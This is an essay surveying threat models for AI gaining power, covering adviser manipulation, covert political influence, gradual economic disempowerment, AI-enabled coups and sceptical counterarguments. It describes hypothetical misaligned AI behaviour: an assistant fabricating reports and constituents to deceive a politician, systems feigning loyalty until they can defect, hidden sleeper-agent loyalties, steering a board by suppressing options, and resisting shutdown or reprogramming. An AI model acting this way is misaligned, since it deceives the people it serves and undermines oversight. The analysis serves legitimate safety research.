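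The last job is to find and fund allies. Sanders and Schneier suggest that software could map the connections between legislators and lobbyists as if they were users of a social network. But an AI can't openly donate to a campaign, so it would need money and a person or company willing to pass it on. This part of lobbying therefore depends on economic power, and disclosure rules could expose the go-between. California already requires automated accounts to reveal that they are bots when they try to influence people about politics, but that rule may do little about an email sent in a real resident's name.

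### The trusted adviser

An adviser may need to persuade only one person. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which a busy politician's AI assistant aims to make her distrust a longtime aide. The assistant has a good record. For example, she once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

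Over a month, the assistant tells her that the aide is working against her. Her chief of staff remarks that the aide is hardly ever in the office. The AI fabricates a think tank report that his foreign policy advice has been poor, and it invents some of the constituents who demand action on the very issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for the evidence in his favour, it gives her the weakest it can find. She believes that half a dozen sources agree, but all of them lead back to the same AI.

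On this account, the assistant can influence the politician without a salesman's tricks. Its advice is nearly always good, so she benefits from trusting it, and if she checked everything she would fall behind rivals who didn't. The assistant may not even need to lie, since it can choose which true facts she sees.

The post answers three objections. The first is that governments might adopt AI too slowly for this to happen, but in January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that leading AI models would soon be on every network in his department. The second is that people might resist beliefs that go against their interests, but an adviser can present almost any belief as good for re-election. The third is that someone might tell the politician the truth, but tobacco executives kept claiming that smoking was safe long after others had tried to correct them, and an AI that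 summarises the news can leave the correction out.

A commenter replied that politicians have always had misaligned advisers, such as technical experts who exaggerate the threats in their own fields and have political biases. These experts influence decisions but have not undone democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to the AIs on almost everything.

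The post's author answered that a human adviser can't work on hundreds of other officials at once, and that politicians have so far done most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise the politician, her staff and her opponents while also deciding what each of them reads. This is a real difference, but the author was imagining systems that outperform people at every remote job, while the commenter was thinking mostly of weaker ones. For weaker systems, the comparison with human advisers is persuasive, because officials can still understand the decisions they make and ask someone else.

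The commenter also thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for a temptation to defer to a very competent adviser. Testing how convincing an AI's messages are could miss this danger entirely, whereas tracking how often officials reject its advice, or check it with someone else, might reveal it.

An AI taking the adviser route needs access to an official, a long record of good advice and some control over what the official sees. A second AI from another company could break that control, so the post recommends placing rival systems where they can catch each other's lies. It also recommends against large shared memories across government, because they would help copies of one AI coordinate. The post expresses doubt about both measures. Rival systems might cooperate, and a politician who saw two of them disagree might assume that one had made an honest mistake.

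### Companions, tutors and search answers

AI systems can also influence people who never ask them for political advice. A child may do homework with an AI tutor, a lonely adult may talk to a companion app every evening, and both may get their news from AI-written search summaries. If a tutor always described limits on data centres as obstacles to progress, the effect after a week would be small, but after fifteen years many voters, teachers and journalists might take that description for granted, and few would remember being persuaded.

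Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to work in a similar way, staying in a community for years and gradually changing its language, symbols and sense of identity. They also describe a way to influence AI systems that someone else controls. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that programs collecting text for AI training will pick them up and the stories will later appear in chatbots' answers. People run the network, but an AI could use the same method.

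The main weakness of this route is that it needs years of regular contact. It also needs users to trust an assistant enough that they don't compare its answers with others. Companies replace their models often, so a system that began influencing users would need its successors to share its goals. Competing assistants would give different answers, and children also learn from parents and friends. Users may prefer a companion that agrees with them, which limits how much it can change their views. Researchers can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times to look for a slant, though a slight one spread over many subjects would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary point of view.

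Culture could also change without any AI seeking power. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the larger danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still aren't wise enough to handle very persuasive systems.

### Steering opinion for a company head

In a fictional account by forecasters, several of these routes work together. An AI is secretly loyal to the head of the company that made it. It advises nearly everyone with ambitions, but gives him the best advice and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also runs most social media feeds, or writes the code for them, and slightly favours stories that flatter him. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The company head then replaces the president's other advisers with his own people until the president is a figurehead.

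In this story a person holds the power, but according to the account, an AI that was exploiting the company head and planning to turn on him later would look the same from the outside.

One reader doubted that such subtle methods could raise anyone's odds of becoming a dictator more than about tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to roughly one in a hundred. The reader didn't think TikTok could have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power a few years ago, even if it had tried, because manipulation strong enough to work would have been obvious to the losing side. The account's author replied that the AI could coordinate its influence on every important person at once and would know what each of them wanted. The reader accepted that an AI far better at politics than any human would probably succeed. The two still disagreed about an AI only as good as the best human politicians. Experiments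 on persuasion don't settle that disagreement, because they rarely involve opponents who are trying to win.

### Bales's polycrisis

Disinformation could also help cause a catastrophe that no AI planned. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "polycrisis" for a set of harms that make each other worse. In his model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will be much worse together than the sum of their separate effects, and the total could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He assumes that at first no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions.

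The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Suppose automation lowers wages and raises company owners' incomes. Wealth becomes more concentrated, and those who lose out feel alienated, which may make them more receptive to disinformation. Disinformation then makes it harder to agree on remedies, such as action against monopolies, so wealth becomes even more concentrated. The rich, who have the most power to act, also have the least reason to, because they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities.

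The total harm depends on how much each round adds compared with the one before. If each round adds half as much, the total approaches twice the harm of the first round. If each adds nine-tenths as much, the total approaches ten times the first, and if the additions don't shrink at all, the harm grows without limit. Bales gives no figures, but he is most worried about loops that fade slowly or not at all.

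He describes three ways a polycrisis could end in catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain almost all power and keep it. Competition might lead to irreversible gradual disempowerment as AI systems pursue narrow targets. Or a misaligned AI might seize control more easily than it could today, because it would already have considerable authority and would face a divided, exhausted society. Such an AI would need much less political skill than the technology's sceptics assume.

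Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. Some interactions would also reduce the harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. The link from disinformation to politics is among the weaker ones, since Bales thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. More economic research supports the link from automation to inequality, and inequality could strain a society even if disinformation persuaded no one.

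## The view that economic power would come first

On the economic view, companies would let AI systems do work, then make decisions, and eventually control assets, because companies that did so would earn more than those that didn't. An AI that made money for its users would therefore not have to persuade them to give it power.

Suppose a grocery wholesaler uses an AI to forecast how much fruit each shop will want. The forecasts are good, so the firm lets the AI place the orders. Prices change by the minute, and the manager who approves each order becomes the slowest part of the business, so the firm gives the AI a budget to spend without asking. A few years later, the AI is leasing warehouses and deciding which growers get loans, though nobody set out to give it power. A rival that kept its manager's approval pays more for fruit that arrives later.

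*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this an erosion of control and describes it as self-reinforcing. Once AI-run operations set the pace, other firms need more AI to keep up, and business moves too fast for the people meant to oversee the AI. This can happen even if the AI's decisions don't match what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use language models, raises the possibility that teams whose human members defer too much to AI could still outcompete people working without it.

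The pressure to let AI systems decide without waiting for people is strongest where speed and price matter most and mistakes do little damage. A wholesaler that orders too many bananas loses a few thousand dollars. But a power company choosing cooling pumps for a reactor has good reason to wait for its engineers, and its regulator will require it to.

### Why the economy serves people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from single firms to the whole economy. They argue that the economy serves people as well as it does mainly because it depends on their labour and spending, and only partly because people steer it deliberately, for example by striking or boycotting. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. (The figures overlap, since one measures income and the other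 spending, and much of the spending comes out of wages.) A woman in a rich city can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay them because somebody wants her work.

If AI replaces a worker, she loses her wage, and firms lose a reason to make what she wants. Earlier machines did not have this effect on the economy as a whole, because they took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person has to know what to calculate, while AI could do both.

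Restrepo (2025), in a chapter on the economics of artificial general intelligence, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages stay above zero, settling at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, but labour's share of GDP falls to zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing as people add computers. Workers also supply firms with money through their savings, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives conditions under which the economy would, within a finite time, stop relying on those savings too.

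Besides competition, Kulveit and colleagues describe several incentives that would speed up the change. AI workers are cheap to copy, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers owe human staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, none of which they owe an AI. Expectations also matter, because a student who thinks AI will soon do the accounts won't train as an accountant, and firms won't pay to train her, so in ten years those firms will need the AI.

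The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or government payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even while the economy booms. Absolute disempowerment requires much more to go wrong, since people start out with property and votes and would have to lose the use of both. Kulveit and colleagues think that could happen because losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another.

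### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described much of this in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure, because developers can use trial and error to reach them. An investor's wealth on paper is easier to measure than her control over what that wealth does. In his first story, she owns shares in increasingly profitable companies and tries to use the profits to change the world, while her advisers manipulate her into believing she has succeeded.

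Christiano's second story involves AI systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system seeking influence would perform well because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain influence. It would earn money for its owners and give them sensible advice for as long as it depended on them. Occasionally a system would stop serving its owners too early, like an automated corporation that disappears with its money. The danger would be greatest once society relied on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they all failed together. Systems seeking influence would then gain more by ignoring their owners than by serving them.

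Christiano also suggested that, because developers improve a system in small steps, it might settle into roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to fake them. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

Catching such systems would prevent what happens in the second story, but it would do little about the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't require any system to be plotting. If the wholesaler replaced its AI with a perfectly honest one, it would still have to let the new AI place the orders.

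### An AI that sets out to get rich

An AI could also seek money on purpose. It might sell programming work under a false name, trade shares with the proceeds, and hire people to do physical work. Unlike the wholesaler's handover, this would be power-seeking.

An AI that earned money would need a way to keep it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) mentions several possibilities. The law might recognise the AI as a person or let it sign for a parent company, or the AI might act through human "puppets" or operate illegally. Using a puppet would be risky, because he could keep the money and the AI would struggle to take him to court. But the AI could stop earning for him, and that threat might deter him more than a contract would.

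A company could be a more dependable legal vehicle for an AI system. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal in the US state of Delaware for a new legal entity that would let an AI agent sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial. In October 2026 the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked the state's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The state was still considering it in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

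Some legal scholars would keep a human owner behind the AI. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) favours giving ownership of an autonomous AI to a parent that people control, partly because property without a clear owner is hard to sell or borrow against and tends to be neglected. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", human-owned legal shells for AI agents. An owner would have little reason to let the AI spend the shell's assets on its own goals. But the owner of a very successful A-corp might let the AI use some of the assets as it liked, as a sort of salary, which would give the AI a legal income.

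### Advice that becomes control

Even when a human legally owns a company's assets, someone else may decide what happens to them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, applies the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is actual control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative.

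Suppose a board has to choose a site for a new factory. Its AI assistant favours a site beside a power station, where it hopes the firm will later build a data centre. The directors would prefer a cheaper site in another town if they knew about it, but the assistant rules it out early over a minor planning problem. It then presents the power-station site alongside two that cost far more. After some debate, the directors unanimously choose the power-station site. The assistant has no vote, but it has steered the decision, and the minutes don't show its influence.

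The assistant could go from controlling one decision to controlling most of them if it took on more of the board's work. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that directors have begun using AI to get through their board papers and to draft challenging questions for meetings. If one system wrote the papers, the questions and the later report on how the decision turned out, it would be assessing its own work.

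Fear of blame also encourages directors to defer to AI. A director who wrongly overrules a usually reliable assistant will have to explain herself, but if she follows its bad advice, she can point out that everybody else did too. Directors must also act in the company's best interests, and where the law equates those with shareholders' interest in profit, a board would find it awkward to reject profitable advice.

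A signature alone doesn't show who is in control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as real only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation. That test would suit a boardroom as well as a laboratory. Directors have some advantages in meeting it, because they hear from auditors, executives and large shareholders, and can remove the assistant with a single vote. The assistant would lose control of the factory decision as soon as anybody else drew up a list of sites. That protection would be weaker if the auditors and executives relied on the same assistant.

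### How a small share could grow

AI-run firms could start very small and still come to dominate an economy if they grew faster than everyone else for long enough. Let *s* be their share of all capital at the start, *a* their yearly growth rate and *h* the growth rate of all other capital. After *t* years, the ratio of AI-run capital to other capital is

*s* / (1 − *s*) × ((1 + *a*) / (1 + *h*))<sup>*t*</sup>

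AI-run firms hold half of all capital when this ratio reaches 1, which takes

*t* = ln((1 − *s*) / *s*) / ln((1 + *a*) / (1 + *h*)) years.

If AI systems started with 1% of all capital and reinvested everything, and their capital grew 20% a year while other capital grew 3%, they would hold half after ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.03) ≈ 4.6 / 0.153 ≈ 30 years. If their capital grew 50% a year, it would take about 12 years.

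Taxes and dividends slow this down by taking money out of the firms. If half of a 20% profit goes to the government or to shareholders, the firms grow by only 10% a year. If the recipients spend the money, the AI-run share still reaches half, but later. If they invest it outside the AI-run firms, other capital grows faster too, and the AI-run share levels off once both kinds of capital grow at the same rate.

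Returns might also fall as the firms use up their best opportunities. The last row of the table shows the result if their lead in growth starts at 17 or 47 percentage points and halves every ten years.

| What happens to profits | AI-run firms earn 20% a year | AI-run firms earn 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The firms reinvest everything | Half of all capital after 30 years | Half after 12 years |
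| Half goes to taxes or dividends, and people spend it | Half after 70 years | Half after 24 years |
| Half goes to taxes or dividends, and people invest it elsewhere | Never half; levels off at 41% | Never half; levels off at 47% |
| The firms reinvest everything, but their lead halves every ten years | Never half; levels off just under 10% | Half after about 21 years; levels off at about 80% |

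The third row reflects a general rule. If people invest all the proceeds of a tax on AI-run firms' profits, the firms' share can't rise above the fraction of profit they keep after tax, however fast they grow. A 50% tax keeps their share below 50%, and a 70% tax keeps it below 30%.

The gap in growth rates matters far more than the speed of growth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that everybody will have equally good AI investment advice, so all capital will earn the same return and everyone's share will stay fixed. AI-run firms that started with 1% of all capital would then keep 1%. But people have to spend some of their returns on food and other needs, so their capital would grow more slowly. If everybody earned 20% a year and people spent half of it while AI-run firms spent nothing, the firms would hold half of all capital after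 53 years.

### Whether human owners would stay in charge

The calculation shows how much capital AI-run firms might hold, but those firms could have human shareholders. Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people will lose their wages, but argues that some will still own the capital and that AI can invest it for them. Competition doesn't require an AI to own anything, because an owner can let it make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profits. Davidson expects great inequality among people, but he doesn't think the economic argument shows that people as a whole would lose out to AI.

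Beren Millidge replies to this kind of objection in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* with the example of Europe's landed aristocracy. The aristocracy owned most of the capital and ran the governments when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force. The new wealth came from factories and railways that other people built. Buying a share of everything wouldn't necessarily have saved the landowners, since most growth came from new firms, and even today's index funds mainly track large established companies. In 2025, a commenter on Davidson's post similarly pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

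Many heirs of the nobility are still rich, as readers of Millidge's essay objected, but this fits his argument, which is about their share of power. He expects people to be much better off than today even as their share of the economy shrinks. His comparison is weaker on ownership, because the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy could own factories, while an AI can't own one unless the law changes or someone holds it on the AI's behalf. Millidge also sees little direct commercial reason to build AI agents that work for themselves.

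Kulveit, replying to Davidson in the comments, argued that ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has almost no say over customs revenue, which centuries ago he could help control and spend. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose this power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. The example still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but the history looks too violent to be a good example of power slipping away gradually and unnoticed.

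### Whether competition would keep AI poor

Competition pushes firms to use AI, but it could also stop AI from getting rich. Davidson argues that if AI systems earned wages, people could keep adding computers and running more copies until those wages barely covered the cost of running each copy. Similarly, in Growiec and colleagues' model of an economy where AI can do every essential task, the share of income that goes to AI software falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots. To gain lasting economic power, an AI would therefore have to own physical capital rather than only sell its services.

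Growiec and colleagues also describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems do own machines. The AI systems respect human property, but their part of the economy grows so much faster that the human part dwindles to almost nothing. That outcome assumes the AI systems keep their earnings for themselves, which Davidson disputes.

Millidge explains how AI agents might get their first savings. A landowner knew what a field would yield and could charge a farmer nearly all of it in rent. He couldn't judge what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept the difference. People renting computers to AI agents would face the same problem. Millidge argues that even if the original owners failed to capture only 1% of new value in each round of growth, their share would keep shrinking. At that rate, it would halve in 69 rounds. If they failed to capture half each time, it would fall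 below 1% in seven.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) that nobody has shown why AI systems would collude against people. He argues that systems in China and America are unlikely to work together, and that cheap models should leave plenty of people owning AI. His point about collusion doesn't apply to the account Kulveit and colleagues give, in which competition among firms causes the harm and no AI has to cooperate with any other. His point about ownership is stronger, because if millions of people own AI systems that work for them, the profits that would have built up in a few AI-run firms go to those people instead.

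### Whether governments could tax or forbid it

Governments could take a large part of AI's earnings even if AI systems came to own capital. Davidson thinks they could easily tax this income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital, or giving everyone a share in it that they can't sell. They think a tax on AI services, such as a charge per token, would be useful mainly in the short run, because in their model little income would go to AI software later. They expect tax havens to flourish unless countries reach an agreement, because capital moves easily. Their policies also assume that no AI has taken over, because an AI that had could set people's incomes at any level.

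Kulveit answers that people would then depend on the state more than ever. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he points out that a property right is often just a row in a database, and means something only while a government is able and willing to enforce it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil. Neither depends on its citizens' work, so both have less reason to look after them, and the paper urges governments to tax AI before they lose that motive. But oil states vary a good deal. Saudi Arabia, one of the paper's examples, spends heavily on its citizens while giving them little say in government, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment.

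People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out society's resistance to its own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to cushion job losses. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment would be smooth and worldwide, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a country that held back could fall far behind economically. If its economy grew 3% a year while a neighbour's grew 20%, the ratio of the neighbour's economy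 to its own would rise 21-fold in 20 years.

Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whether well-behaved AI would solve the problem. Davidson thinks that if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, the few dozen people running the leading states and companies would see the danger and could agree to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite such AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in human hands. Kulveit replies that a government's AI might serve the government as an institution, with its leaders just approving whatever the AI proposed. Davidson asks why the leaders wouldn't notice and change the AI's instructions. They would have every reason to, so Kulveit's argument is more convincing about ordinary citizens losing power than about presidents and chief executives losing it.

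Citizens who could no longer gain leverage by withholding their labour would need another source of leverage over AI systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that rights to own property and make contracts prevent conflict only while an AI gains more from trading with people than from breaking its agreements. Control over chips and data centres could give people leverage even after their labour had lost its value. But a government that got most of its revenue from AI-run firms would lose some of that revenue whenever it switched one off.

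## The view that AI systems would not hold power of their own

The accounts that put technology, influence or money first all assume that a capable AI could end up with power nobody meant it to have. Sceptics doubt this for different reasons. Some think institutions won't give AI systems enough access to matter. Others expect AI to create enormous power but think people will hold it. Still others argue that an AI with its own goals would gain more from trading with people than from overpowering them.

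### Intelligence is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known sceptical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and accept that it will probably keep getting more capable. But they think its power matters more, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare an AI with people who use AI. They expect the AI alone to win easily only at a few tasks, such as chess, where fast calculation decides the result. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, takes its title from this distinction between intelligence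 and power.

On this account, an AI gets power when somebody lets it act, and people don't let it do important things until it has done less important ones well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and would never give it access to a factory. Organisations can also limit systems they trust by giving them only the files and tools their jobs require, cutting them off automatically when they cross a set threshold, and auditing them regularly.

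Many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. A slow institution is holding back the change, and it would hold back the use of a more capable AI too.

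The job market has so far changed about as slowly as they expected. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay but asks what would follow if it were wrong, notes that employment and wages for radiologists are still rising. He also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, not even translation or customer support.

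Other claims now look weaker. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They still see a large obstacle, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. They describe a growing gap between tasks like these and tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics. AI's success in mathematics in 2026 makes chess look less like a rare exception.

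Narayanan has also become clearer about what could overturn the argument. In 2025 he and Kapoor said that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because of limits outside the AI, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended their framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He is now closer to the technology-first view, at least about what evidence would decide between the two.

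Slow adoption doesn't show that AI will end up with little power, since firms could take 30 years to hand over their decisions and AI would still end up making them. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that organisations adopt technology slowly where safety is at stake, but argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

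An AI can also take access without permission. In July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached four accounts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers thought the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Their assessment supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary defences matter.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI could earn access by behaving well for as long as it depended on people, like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's second story. It would then pass the tests that the paperclip robot fails. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and they point out that developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals. They may be right, but safety would then depend on how well developers can detect deception, and much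 less on the caution of banks and hospitals, which would see only a reliable product.

Their comparison between an AI and people with AI has a similar problem, because it assumes that the people's AI is on their side. They predict, for example, that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander objected that there is no particular reason evolution would have made humans as good as possible at forecasting. They answered that human skill depends on tools as well as biology, so better AI would improve the human teams too. But a team would do worse with an AI that was quietly misleading it.

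*AI as Normal Technology* also concedes much to the economic view. It argues that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, either the person will start approving things without checking them or a less safe competitor will win. It prefers monitoring and audits, and expects badly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. That would protect a firm from an AI that makes mistakes, but not from a profitable one. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, has described a fairly near future in which chief executives seem able to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI.

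Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that institutions guard some routes to power better than others. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, because anyone could see who was responsible for a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor say this didn't happen with social media, where researchers still argue about what harm the recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. An AI that slowly changed its users' political views would be more like social media. The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate analysis. Leaving it out is reasonable when analysing most of the economy, but a theory of whether AI could gain power needs to cover the military.

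### People would hold the power

Even if institutions let AI act freely, its power might still belong to people. Every AI system has an owner who can give it instructions or replace it. A president or chief executive who wanted to use AI to take control would care more than anyone else about its loyalty, and wouldn't knowingly rely on a system with plans of its own. On this view, the danger is that a person will use an obedient AI to take control.

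Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe that danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning and hacking, and identify three things that would make a coup easier.

An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader, so he would not have to rely on generals and officials who might turn against him. For example, tension with a rival country might lead an army to replace soldiers with robots in a hurry. If the robots' makers trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict, the robots would follow some illegal orders. After a coup, the leader could replace even loyal supporters with AI, and would no longer need to keep anyone happy.

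AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until systems loyal to him controlled military robots and no other human knew of their loyalty. Researchers have built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

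Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. One person might direct millions of them to hack into the army's existing robots, or to design weapons without human staff who could blow the whistle. Controlling part of the army might be enough, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Exclusive access would also help with the other two methods. For example, a chief executive with the best AI researchers could hide a system's loyalty too well for government inspectors to find.

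Hadshar has written separately about how power could also concentrate without a coup, more slowly and through wealth. A company that automated its work could keep the money it once spent on wages, buy up its suppliers and fund political campaigns. A government that relied on the company for tax revenue and military software would hesitate to regulate it. All of this could be legal, so generals and judges might never have to choose a side.

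Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that people might lose the power they took. They say that a leader could stage a coup with AI systems that, without his knowing it, only pretended to share his goals. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

A misaligned AI could benefit from each of the methods they describe. Human soldiers can disobey an AI as well as a president, so a president who replaces them with robots loses people who might have defended him. Engineers who train a system to hide its loyalty teach it to pass inspections while concealing a goal. If it ends up with a goal they didn't intend, the secrecy will keep outsiders from finding out. Exclusive access leaves fewer people who might notice odd behavior. The slower route also leaves fewer people to deceive, since an AI that managed the money of a few very rich owners would need only their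 trust.

A leader's concern for loyalty would be a good defence against an openly disloyal AI, but a much weaker one against an AI that was good at pretending to be loyal, especially if the leader had dismissed the human engineers and had to use one AI to inspect another. So the sceptics have a strong case that people would take the power at first, but a weaker case that they would keep it.

### Trade instead of seizure

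In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether attacking people would be the best strategy for an AI with its own goals. They think it might be under current law, because an AI system is its company's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it will want to switch the first one off or reprogram it. Like Russell's coffee robot, the AI then has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to act fast. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if neither attacked, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

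Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple promise not to shut AIs down would help. People would have to give something up to keep the promise, so the AIs would expect them to break it. People who expected AI to become stronger would also be tempted to attack while they still could. A peace contract wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue.

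Instead, they would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They explain the benefit with an ordinary sale. The goods are worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, who could pay 3. The table shows what each side ends up with, the buyer first.

| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| No payment and no delivery | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
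| Delivery but no payment | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Payment but no delivery | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Payment and delivery | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without a contract, the buyer does better by not paying, whether or not the seller delivers. The seller likewise does better by not delivering, so the sale never happens. If a court makes cheaters pay, cheating has a payoff of 2 and honesty a payoff of 3, so both keep their word. An AI might similarly trade people a cure for a cancer for computing power. No single deal would prevent a war, but Salib and Goldstein argue that billions of them could make peace worth more to each side than what it could take by force.

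Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has made a similar case in online essays. He argues that agents with different goals usually compromise because fighting wastes resources, and that an AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has more reason to rebel. AI systems might also want courts to protect them from one another.

The main reply is that trade prevents conflict only while each side needs what the other has. Salib and Goldstein compare trade between people and AI to the relationship between predators and the small fish that swim safely into their mouths and clean their teeth. The predator needs the fish because it can't clean its own teeth, but a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to do everything people do.

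Salib and Goldstein answer that people could still have something to sell even then, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or $50 an hour checking invoices. If its time is limited, it does better to design drugs and pay a person to check the invoices, even if the person is slower. The argument is weaker for software than for a busy human expert, because software can be copied. If wages fell to the cost of running another copy, as in Restrepo's model, comparative advantage might leave people with some work but not enough income to live on.

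A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose an AI earns *a* a year by itself and gains *g* from trading with people, and could earn an extra *r* if it had the land, energy and computers that people use. If it tries to take over, it succeeds with probability *p* and gets *a* + *r*, or fails and gets nothing. It does better to trade as long as

*p* < (*a* + *g*) / (*a* + *r*)

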